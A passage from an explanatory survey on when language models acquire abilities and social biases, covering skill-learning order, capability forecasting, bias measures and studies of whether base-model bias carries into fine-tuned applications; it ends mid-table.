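An experiment by Elhady and colleagues, also described in the survey, supports the view that many test scores depend on in-context learning. The team continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque text, once with 20% English mixed in and once with none. The two versions became almost equally good at predicting Basque. But the version with English gained eight points on Basque multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other made no similar gain. The version without English had lost nearly all its in-context learning ability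 within 2,000 steps. This decline did not show up in the loss on Basque text, which is also a problem for the two-step method.

Attributing an ability to in-context learning still leaves unexplained why larger models make better use of examples. Induction heads are part of the answer, though perhaps not all of it. In 2025 work on abstract reasoning, Yang and colleagues found a different set of attention heads that continue patterns of abstract variables rather than particular words. These appeared in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, whereas GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion lacked a robust version of an earlier part of the same mechanism. Because GPT-2 is also older and had different training data, size may not be the reason.

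### The order in which models learn skills

If models learn skills in a consistent order, the skills a model already has give some indication of what it will learn next. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks. There were 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, and 38 that combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers checked each model about every 20 billion tokens during the first trillion tokens of training and noted when it first got 80% of a task's answers right.

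The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, word forms such as plurals, and translation, with harder and combined tasks last. A combined task appeared no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3.

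The consistency depended on using a fixed pass mark. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest that a fixed mark is more meaningful because a weak model, whose best score is low, can reach most of that score early without being able to do the task. But a fixed mark also ties all the tasks a model never learns for last place. Two models that fail the same hard tasks will therefore agree on part of the order even though neither learned those tasks.

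The team also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks they had set aside, by comparing the model's internal activity on each task with its activity on others. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The method can fill in a missing curve, but it can't yet forecast a future ability. The researchers measured the activity on prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task, and they used the other tasks' scores from the same points in training.

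*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) made forecasts within a training run, though only for induction, the ability to copy repeated sequences, and mainly in two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages. An attention head that looks at the preceding token formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the way through training. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the moment it appeared in all 15 runs set aside for testing.

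The early sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs that Howe designed to prevent induction from developing. In the language used for these runs, looking at the preceding token was useful for another reason. Howe eliminated the false alarms by also requiring a change in behaviour. Howe does not claim that the method works for the largest models, and points out that most abilities of concern have no known early sign.

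### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend in hacking skill

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit flaws in software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

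The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for flaws, so some of the increase could have come from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was probably better at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

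A model can be ahead of a trend over time without any sudden jump in ability with scale. Epoch AI's trend line is based on release dates, and developers change many things between releases, including model size, training data, post-training and the tools a model can use. A model can be months ahead because its developer increased its size more than usual. Suppose an index rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and that computation normally grows tenfold every two years. A developer that used twice the usual computation would be about seven months ahead of the trend, even though the index rose smoothly with scale.

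This may be roughly what happened with Claude Mythos. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the newsletter writer thezvi argued that the model fit the existing trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models effectively was a break from it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute similarly called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

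A smooth trend over time could also hide a jump with scale. An index of fifteen benchmarks averages out a sudden gain on any one of them, and different developers may cross the same threshold months apart. To look for a jump, Anthropic would have to train several sizes of the model on the same data, give them the same tools and run the same test on each. The trend over time is still useful for planning. Someone extending it in early 2026 would have correctly predicted attacks of this quality but wrongly expected them around November.

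### Abilities that nobody thought to test

That forecast was possible because people had been testing models' hacking skills for years. By contrast, GPT-3's in-context learning surprised its developers. The two-step method and fine-tuning both need a test for the ability, and Liu and colleagues' order covers only the tasks on their list.

Past test results help a little in predicting new ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on thousands of BIG-Bench results. The network explained more than 95% of the variation in held-out results when its training data included similar ones, but its accuracy fell on new combinations of tasks and model families. Abilities that Wei and colleagues would call emergent were harder to predict than others, though not impossible.

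It may be more promising to start from the training text. Gu and colleagues (2025), also covered in the survey, studied how often a fact has to appear in the text before a model learns it. They found that the required frequency falls with the number of parameters $M$ as

$$f \propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how fast the loss on ordinary web text falls with size. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a model twice as large can learn facts that appear about 40% as often. The rule held for invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia. A developer could use it to estimate what a larger model will pick up without writing a test for each item, but it would need to know what is in its training text, and facts are easier to count than skills or prejudices.

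## What bias in a base model is and when it is learned

Testing whether applications inherit bias requires a measurable definition of bias. Here, bias means a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition. A model can harm people by how it describes them, such as by repeating a stereotype, or by how it treats them, such as by denying someone an opportunity.

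Bias differs from plain error in being systematic. A hiring tool that overlooks one qualified woman has made a mistake. If it overlooks qualified women twice as often as qualified men, it is biased, even if it is usually right. A tool that is wrong about 10% of applicants in every group is inaccurate but not biased in this sense.

The definition also leaves out cognitive biases, which are faults of reasoning such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. A model with a political leaning, such as favouring higher taxes, is biased under this definition only if it also treats supporters of one party worse than others.

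A measured difference is not necessarily unjust. Most American nurses are women, so a model that usually calls a nurse "she" both reflects the workforce and repeats a stereotype. People who accept the measurement may still disagree about whether the model should change.

### Measuring bias before and after adaptation

A common way to measure upstream bias, the bias in the base model itself, is to compare two sentences that differ only in the stereotype. One might describe Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. The log-probability gap is the average difference between such sentences over $N$ pairs:

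$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log P(x_i^{\text{stereo}}) - \log P(x_i^{\text{anti}})\right]$$

Here $\log P$ is the log probability of a sentence divided by its number of tokens. If it averages −3.0 for the stereotyped sentences and −3.1 for the others, the gap is 0.1, so tokens in the stereotyped sentences are about 10% more probable on average.

Many researchers report a simpler score, the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. A score of 50% means no overall preference. It ignores the size of each preference, so it can rank models differently than the average gap does. A model that favors the stereotyped sentence by 0.01 in every pair scores 100%, with an average gap of 0.01. A model that favors it by 1 in 60% of pairs, and favors the opposite sentence by 1 in the rest, scores 60%, but its average gap is 0.2, twenty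 times as large.

Downstream bias is a difference in what the adapted model or application does. For a tool that selects people, one measure is the ratio of true positive rates:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{qualified, group A})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{qualified, group B})}$$

If a tool shortlists 60 of 100 qualified women and 80 of 100 qualified men, the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being shortlisted. However, the judgement of who is qualified may also be biased. Steed and colleagues used measures of both kinds to study fine-tuning.

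### Testing for inheritance

A gap of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.75 are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show whether one caused the other. To find out, researchers need the causal test described earlier, in which they change only the upstream bias and see whether the downstream bias changes.

Suppose a base model has a gap of 0.30, and a CV ranker built on it has a ratio of 0.75. Researchers retrain the base model so that the gap falls to 0.05, then repeat the fine-tuning with the same data and settings. If the ratio rises to 0.95, most of the disparity came from the base model. If it rises only to 0.76, the disparity came from somewhere else, probably the fine-tuning data.

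Changing only a model's bias is hard. Removing prejudiced text from the training data also removes whatever else the model would have learned from that text, so the new model may be worse at reading CVs. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so researchers need several runs of each version.

For any one bias and application, there are four outcomes to tell apart:

| Outcome | Base model | Application in ordinary use | Application under wider testing |
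|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Overwritten | Biased | Not biased | Not biased |
| Hidden in ordinary use | Biased | Not biased | Biased |
| Newly introduced | Not biased | Biased | Biased |

Only the causal test can tell a bias that was carried over from an identical one that fine-tuning introduced.

### An invoice reader and a CV ranker

A company might build two applications on a base model that associates engineering with men. The first reads invoices and returns each payment's due date. The association is still in the model's weights, but it is unlikely to show in the application's output, which can only be a date.

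The invoice reader could still inherit a different bias. If the base model learned mostly from American text, it may read 03/04/2026 as March 4. Suppliers in countries that write the day first would then be paid on the wrong date more often than American suppliers, although no stereotype is involved.

The second application ranks CVs for engineering jobs, so the association could affect the ranking in many ways. If the ranker puts Mark above Maria when their CVs are otherwise identical, the bias has probably carried over. Careful fine-tuning might overwrite it, so that no clue to an applicant's gender changes the ranking. Or the ranker might treat Mark and Maria equally but rank an applicant lower for captaining a women's football team, in which case swapping names alone would not reveal the bias. If the company fine-tunes on its own past decisions and its managers used to reject older applicants,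 the ranker may also acquire an age bias that the base model never had.

### Bias that standard tests miss

Real models show something like the football-team case. The standard test is BBQ, the set of stereotype questions mentioned earlier. One of its questions describes an old man and a younger man talking in a park, then asks which of them has trouble remembering things. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. For such ambiguous questions, the bias score is

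$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereo}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1\right)$$

where $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that pick one of the people and $n_{\text{stereo}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype. If a model correctly declines to choose 60% of the time, and three-quarters of its other answers are stereotyped, it scores 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. A model that guesses at random scores about zero.

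Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, replaced the group labels with hints. For example, Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin. Across eight open-weight models, the average bias score on ambiguous questions was 0.05 when the text named the groups and 0.32 when it hinted at them. Hints about caste produced the highest average, 0.59. When the researchers replaced the hints with irrelevant details, such as owning a blue pen, the models answered at least 93% of the ambiguous questions correctly, so the question format did not cause the bias.

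People rarely state their age or religion when they write to a chatbot, so the version with hints may be closer to ordinary use than the standard test. If so, the standard test can miss bias that users encounter. Vedula and colleagues did not trace the bias to any stage of training, so their results don't establish that it came from the base models.

### How early a model learns stereotypes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints to find out when bias appears. Most came from Pythia and from the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model family. The OLMo 2 checkpoints covered pretraining, a shorter "mid-training" stage on different data, and post-training. The team scored each checkpoint by the percentage of sentence pairs in which it gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The pairs came from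 two collections, CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,677 pairs covering race, age, disability and other categories, and StereoSet, which has 2,106.

In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the bias scores rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining, and then levelled off. In a separate run of the early steps with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 56% after 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of full pretraining. By the scale-based definition, this bias isn't emergent, because even small models acquire it.

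The 46% is odd because an untrained network has learned no stereotypes and should score about 50%. By category, it scored 21% on religion and 57% on gender. An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, so these scores probably reflect how many tokens each sentence needs for its length. A score of 50% is therefore not a reliable sign of no bias in a single category. By step 10,000 the religion score had risen 14 points to 35%, a move toward stereotypes even though a score below 50% would normally be read as a preference against them. The gender score had risen only 3 points, to 60%.

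Bias rose along with general language ability during the pretraining of the small OLMo 2 model. The correlation between the model's CrowS-Pairs score and its skill at predicting the last word of a passage was 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since any two quantities that rise early and then level off will be strongly correlated.

The link with particular words in the training text is more informative. Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly two words are associated by their pointwise mutual information:

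$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here $P(u)$ and $P(v)$ are the frequencies of the two words, and $P(u,v)$ is how often they occur within 40 words of each other. If "Italy" occurs with "lazy" twice as often as chance would predict, and with "diligent" half as often, the PMIs are 1 and −1. The difference of 2 measures how strongly the text favours the stereotype.

The researchers used a sample of the model's own training text to calculate this difference for each sentence pair. They then checked whether the models showed stronger stereotyped preferences on pairs where the text favoured the stereotype more, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. They found no such relationship before training. From step 2,000 onwards, they found it on both collections of pairs in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training.

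This fits the idea that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns which words go together in general. This is only a correlation, and a crude one, because a sentence denying that Italians are lazy also puts the two words together. But the idea would make it unsurprising that models learn stereotypes early, since they tend to learn the most widely useful patterns first.

### The effects of chance and training data

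Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed. Bias rose early in training in all ten. Their final overall scores on CrowS-Pairs were within 3.94 percentage points of each other, so choosing a different seed would have done little to reduce the overall bias that an application could inherit. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied more, by 19.44 points.

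Much of that difference is due to the number of pairs. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so 19.44 points is 14 pairs. If a coin toss decided the result of every pair in every run, ten runs would typically span about 18 points on 72 pairs and a little under 4 points on all 1,677. The results therefore don't show that bias about appearance is unusually sensitive to the seed. One model's score in such a small category is also a poor basis for judging a training method. Choosing a seed for its neutral score wouldn't help much, because the seeds with the most neutral scores were different on the two collections of pairs.

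The team also compared 25 models, each with 1 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of text. This is closer to the causal test because only the training data differed between the models. Removing Reddit posts from one mixture brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both collections. But it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two collections, so whether it reduced racial bias depends on the collection.

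Blending two sources of text did not produce a steady trend either:

| Share of text from DCLM-Baseline (the rest from Dolma 1.7) | StereoSet score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The range is about 2.5 points. The variation between the Pythia seeds suggests that five models trained on identical data could easily differ by 2 points, so the peak at 75% may be chance. All five models preferred the stereotyped sentence in more than 60% of pairs. Switching from one broad collection of web text to another apparently does little to remove such preferences.

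### Stability through post-training

In the OLMo 2 models, the overall scores stayed roughly level through mid-training and post-training. To see whether the cause inside the models had also stayed the same, Yahia and colleagues examined versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, before and after post-training. The test had three steps:

1. They ran a pair of sentences through a model and recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token.
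2. They ran the pair again with random noise added to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", to disrupt the cue for the stereotype.
3. They repeated the noisy run with one recorded activation restored, and measured how much of the original preference came back.

The measure of recovery was

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{restored}} - g_{\text{noisy}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{noisy}}}$$

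where $g$ is the log-probability gap in each run. A value of 1 means that the preference returned in full, and 0 means that none of it did. The same layers and word positions mattered before and after post-training. The team then took activations from the base model and inserted them into the post-trained one, and also did the reverse. The borrowed activations restored about as much of the preference as a model's own.

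The strength of the preferences changed somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, the gap grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it shrank slightly in all three.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers have to intervene during pretraining to reduce bias effectively. Their evidence supports this for fairly small models' preferences between sentences, but doesn't establish it for the behaviour of applications.

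### Why sentence preferences are not application behaviour

A sentence-preference score records which of two given sentences has the higher probability under a model. Applications rarely make that choice. A support assistant may never write either sentence, and a CV ranker returns a ranking. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped sentence a probability of two in a trillion and the other sentence a probability of one in a trillion. The pair counts in full as a preference for the stereotype, though the model would almost never produce either sentence.

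Different measures can also give different results for the same model. When Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. Because BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, these models' bias scores were close to zero, although the sentence pairs showed clear preferences. BBQ also can't replace observing an application in use. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting*, argue that templates and multiple-choice questions are too simple to represent what real users ask.

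Open-ended writing is closer to real use. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 write 9,600 short stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying the person's gender. A separate model classified each story as being about a man or a woman. The researchers compared the base model with the versions produced by three successive stages of post-training.

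Stereotypes about jobs persisted through post-training, and carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. But each stage made female characters more common overall. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the base model. If half of the base model's characters were female, that would raise the share to about 76%. The base model already produced female characters more often than American employment statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations the team first considered, so post-training amplified an existing tendency.

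Part of the increase may come from the prompts, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions were told to write a story. That difference can't explain why the odds kept rising from one later version to the next, since all of them received instructions. The data used in the first stage of post-training doesn't explain the increase either. It contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, but most of its mentions of these occupations were associated with men.

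The sentence-pair results and the stories are compatible because a model can keep ranking jobs in the same order, from most male to most female, while making every job more female. An employer who uses the model to write fictional job profiles would notice the change, but a test of whether the ranking stayed the same would not detect it.

### Whether larger models are more biased

*Bigger and Meaner?*, a 2024 study of the language model BERT, points out that larger models fit their training data better, including its harmful patterns. This is a reason to expect bias to grow with scale, but the study also notes that some biases level off or shrink as models grow.

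According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), larger models showed more bias in the BIG-Bench results when the context left the answer open, for example in whether they expected a boy or a girl to grow up to be a good doctor. Larger models are better at reading context that settles the question. Without such context, a model can only rely on associations from its training data, which a larger model may have learned more precisely.

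Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic with eight models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All were assistants trained on human preferences, so the results are not about base models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the bias score stayed near zero in models smaller than 22 billion parameters and then rose abruptly to about 0.20. The smaller models answered accurately when the context contained the answer, so their low scores were not simply a failure to understand the questions.

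The researchers then added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. In the largest model, this cut the bias score by about 43%. When they also had the model write out how it could avoid stereotypes before answering, the reduction was about 84%. The instructions helped larger models more, so the models that were most biased by default were the best at avoiding bias when asked. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that this ability emerges at 22 billion parameters.

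Their other tests make it harder to say that bias simply grows with scale. In one, the models filled in a missing pronoun for someone in a given occupation. The correlation between a model's use of female pronouns and the share of women in each job was about 0.6 at every size, but larger models followed instructions better. The largest could bring the correlation close to 0 when asked to avoid stereotypes, or close to 1 when told the actual percentages.

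In the third test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class. Without any instruction about fairness, the 52-billion-parameter model was about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the difference was 3 points. When the researchers asked the larger model to ignore race and to reason about fairness first, the disparity reversed, and the model was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student than the white one. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on whether this reversal is desirable, since that depends on the context and the law.

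### How much depends on size and how much on training

Researchers soon found the same effect below the threshold of 22 billion parameters. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion, also became less biased when asked. On BBQ it did better than every Llama 2 model they tried, including one with 70 billion parameters. They credit Phi-3's safety training.

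They then name 3.8 billion parameters as the new threshold, but it has the same weakness as the old one. The next smaller model had 1 billion parameters and came from a different developer, so either its size or its training could explain its failure. The ability to follow instructions can also make a model more biased. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters to be biased, the models gave more stereotyped answers on every test.

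Some researchers doubt that the models recognise a moral problem at all. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that the models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. For someone building a CV ranker, it matters more whether the instruction works reliably on the CVs the ranker will see.

Among newer models, the effect of size depends on the test. Marcuzzi and colleagues used three tests to measure gender bias in three sizes of Qwen2.5. The first column of scores shows how much more accurately a model matches pronouns to occupations when the answer fits a stereotype. The second comes from BBQ questions with the "can't tell" option removed. The third shows how far the model favours women over men when it gives someone a benefit or opportunity. On all three, zero means no bias and the maximum is 100.

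| Model size | Pronouns | BBQ | Preference for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 20.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 14 billion | 11.5 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 6.7 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

As model size increased, one bias fell by two-thirds, another barely changed and the third grew. The correct answers on the pronoun test are in the text, so the improvement on that test may come from better reading comprehension, much as with BIG-Bench's unambiguous questions.

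These scores come from prompts in error-free English. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added mistakes typical of English learners to about 20% of the words, the largest model's pronoun score rose from 6.7 to 10.4 and the smallest model's from 20.0 to 23.1. The largest model was still less biased, but people who write imperfect English would see more bias from either model than the standard test measures.

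Vedula and colleagues found in *ImplicitBBQ* that larger models did not show less hidden bias. Among open-weight models, two of the smallest, with about 4 and 7 billion parameters, had the lowest bias scores, at 0.26. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest, 0.40, and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model scored 0.35. Asking for fair answers reduced the average score by 60%, and adding five worked examples brought the reduction to 84%, though considerable caste bias remained.

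The three commercial models in the study had much lower average scores, but opposite biases can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.00, yet it scored 0.36 (strongly stereotyped) on hints about where people came from and between −0.15 and −0.19 (leaning against the stereotypes) on religion, gender and social class.

Less public detail is available about the strongest recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June, reports that they respond to prompts about bias roughly as well as Anthropic's earlier models did. Comparing releases can't isolate the effect of scale here, just as it can't for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill.

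## What task-specific fine-tuning does to inherited bias

The inheritance argument depends on adaptation leaving a base model's biases in place. From 2020 to 2024, researchers mostly tested this on classifiers. They fine-tuned a pretrained model to sort texts or photographs into categories, then checked whether it made more mistakes about some groups of people than others. The language models in these studies had at most a few hundred million parameters, and GPT-3 was already hundreds of times larger, so the results are a doubtful guide to today's assistants. But small models take little compute to retrain, so researchers could change a model's bias and measure the effect after fine-tuning.

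### Biographies and toxic comments

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, ran a version of the causal test on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it for two tasks. In the first, the model predicts which of 28 occupations a person has from their online biography. The dataset has more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. They measured downstream bias as the ratio of true positive rates between biographies that originally said "she" and those that said "he".

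In the second task, the model decides whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic. Here the bias is how much more often the model wrongly flags harmless comments that mention a particular group, such as gay people or Muslims, than harmless comments in general.

Before fine-tuning, the team altered RoBERTa in one of three ways:

- They replaced all its weights with random ones, which erased everything it had learned in pretraining.
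- They added random noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens.
- For the biographies, they applied SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in which embeddings of male and female sentences differ and subtracts them.

If $h$ is an embedding and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the gender directions, SentDebias computes

$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma \sum_j \langle h, v_j \rangle\, v_j$$

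where $\langle h, v_j \rangle$ is the amount of $h$ that lies along $v_j$. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the gender component, and the team tried values up to 50.

SentDebias greatly reduced RoBERTa's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she", but the fine-tuned classifier hardly changed. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

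Replacing RoBERTa's pretrained weights with random ones made little difference to bias in the biography task either. Across the 28 occupations, the classifier's biases with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93. The network with random weights learned nearly the same pattern of bias from the biographies alone, without RoBERTa's stereotypes. Pretraining did raise accuracy, from 80% to 86%.

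For the toxic comments, the correlation was lower, at 0.64. The typical bias shrank somewhat without pretraining, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not. This comparison is also harder to interpret, because accuracy fell from 94% to 67%.

### Why the two biases were correlated

In the unaltered RoBERTa, upstream and downstream bias were correlated, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across terms for groups of people. Someone who measured only these correlations would probably have concluded that the bias had carried over.

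Steed and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to a common cause. The web text used for pretraining and the data used for fine-tuning come from the same culture, so both associate nurses with women and "gay" with insults. To check, the team fitted a regression of the form

$$\log(\text{TPR ratio}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{upstream bias}) + \beta_2\,(\text{share of "she" biographies})$$

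with further terms for the test sentence and the version of the model. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio. Reducing upstream bias by as much as SentDebias had for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. In the unaltered model, $\beta_1$ was positive when the regression left out the share of "she" biographies and slightly negative when it included it. The fine-tuning data therefore accounts for the whole positive relationship in the biographies.

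The same explanation is weaker for the comments. After the team adjusted for how often each group's name appeared in toxic comments, the coefficient on upstream bias stayed at about 0.57. With a different measure of upstream bias, the same adjustment lowered the coefficient from 0.40 to 0.29, and it was no longer statistically significant. Across the altered models, a typical difference in upstream bias was associated with a 3.7% rise in false positives, compared with 6.3% for a 10-point increase in toxic mentions. The fine-tuning data mattered more, but the base model's bias was not negligible.

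### Whether debiasing had removed the bias

SentDebias may have had little effect downstream because it did not really remove the bias. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested it and two other upstream methods on BERT and ALBERT, which are broadly similar to RoBERTa. They trained a simple classifier to tell male words from female ones by their embeddings, then gave it words such as "nurse" and "engineer". After SentDebias, the classifier was less confident about ALBERT's embeddings, but it still matched the words to their stereotypical gender almost as accurately as before. Fine-tuning could pick up the same remaining gender associations.

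Standard measures of upstream bias also gave conflicting results about which debiasing methods worked. Context-debias drastically reduced bias on one measure but increased it on another. For SentDebias, the pattern was reversed.

Tokpo and colleagues also argue that Steed's team used an unsuitable upstream measure, because SentDebias neutralises the pronouns themselves and so lowers the score automatically. These objections to the SentDebias result are fair, but they do not affect the comparison with random weights, which contain no traces of gender.

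The problem of measurement is older than RoBERTa. In Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, the models were word embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the sentence. A common test of bias in such embeddings compares a word $w$ with two sets of words, such as male words $A$ and female words $B$:

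$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two words have similar embeddings. If "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.5 with the male words and 0.3 with the female words, its score is 0.2.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some of the training sentences or by moving the embeddings of stereotyped words closer together or further apart. They then used the embeddings to build systems that detect hate speech in English and Spanish and systems that work out whom an English pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of models, they found no consistent relationship between bias in the embeddings and bias in the systems. For pronouns, the relationship was moderately positive with one type of embedding and absent with the other. For hate speech, it was sometimes negative.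 Training cannot have caused this inconsistency by overwriting the embeddings, because the researchers kept them fixed while they trained each system.

Part of the reason was that the two measures often concerned different biases. A test of whether "engineer" is closer to male words may have little to do with whether a system overlooks abuse aimed at women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with upstream tests built from the words in the downstream tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but remained weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an upstream measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias lost all correlation when it was calculated on a different dataset.

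Results for image models are similarly mixed. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built systems that caption images and answer questions about them, using 29 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They found no consistent pattern in 28 comparisons of upstream and downstream bias. The upstream score also depended on which pictures were used. For example, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures of guitars. A missing correlation is therefore weak evidence that bias did not transfer, and the correlation in RoBERTa was similarly weak evidence of transfer.

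### Removing a group from the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues also altered the fine-tuning data instead of the model. They balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the pattern of bias barely changed. The results before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of this work with BERT, which has 110 million parameters, and balancing failed again. They then took the words common in the biographies and deleted the 75 that BERT represented most similarly to "he" or "she". This reduced the pretrained model's bias in every occupation. Other words in a biography can reveal gender just as well as pronouns do.

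The comments produced the strongest evidence that pretraining matters. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned a term for a group of people, so the fine-tuning data contained nothing about those groups. They then fine-tuned the pretrained RoBERTa and the version with random weights on the remaining comments. The table shows how closely each model's pattern of bias matched that of the ordinary classifier.

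| Starting model | Fine-tuning data mentions the groups | Every mention removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pretrained classifier kept almost the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93) toward groups whose mentions had been removed from its fine-tuning data. For example, it labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Without pretraining, the pattern disappeared. The correlation measures how similar the patterns were, not how much bias remained, and removing the mentions did lower the false positive rate somewhat.

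This fits with the finding that debiasing the base model changes little, because either source can be enough to produce the bias. As an illustration, suppose that the classifier's final association between a group and toxicity is a weighted average:

$$b = \frac{k\,b_{\text{pre}} + n\,b_{\text{data}}}{k + n}$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ is the association from pretraining, $b_{\text{data}}$ is the association in the fine-tuning data, $n$ is the number of fine-tuning examples about the group, and $k$ is the number of examples that would carry as much weight as pretraining. In this example, both associations are 0.6, $k$ is 50 and $n$ is 1,000.

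| Change | Final association |
|---|---|
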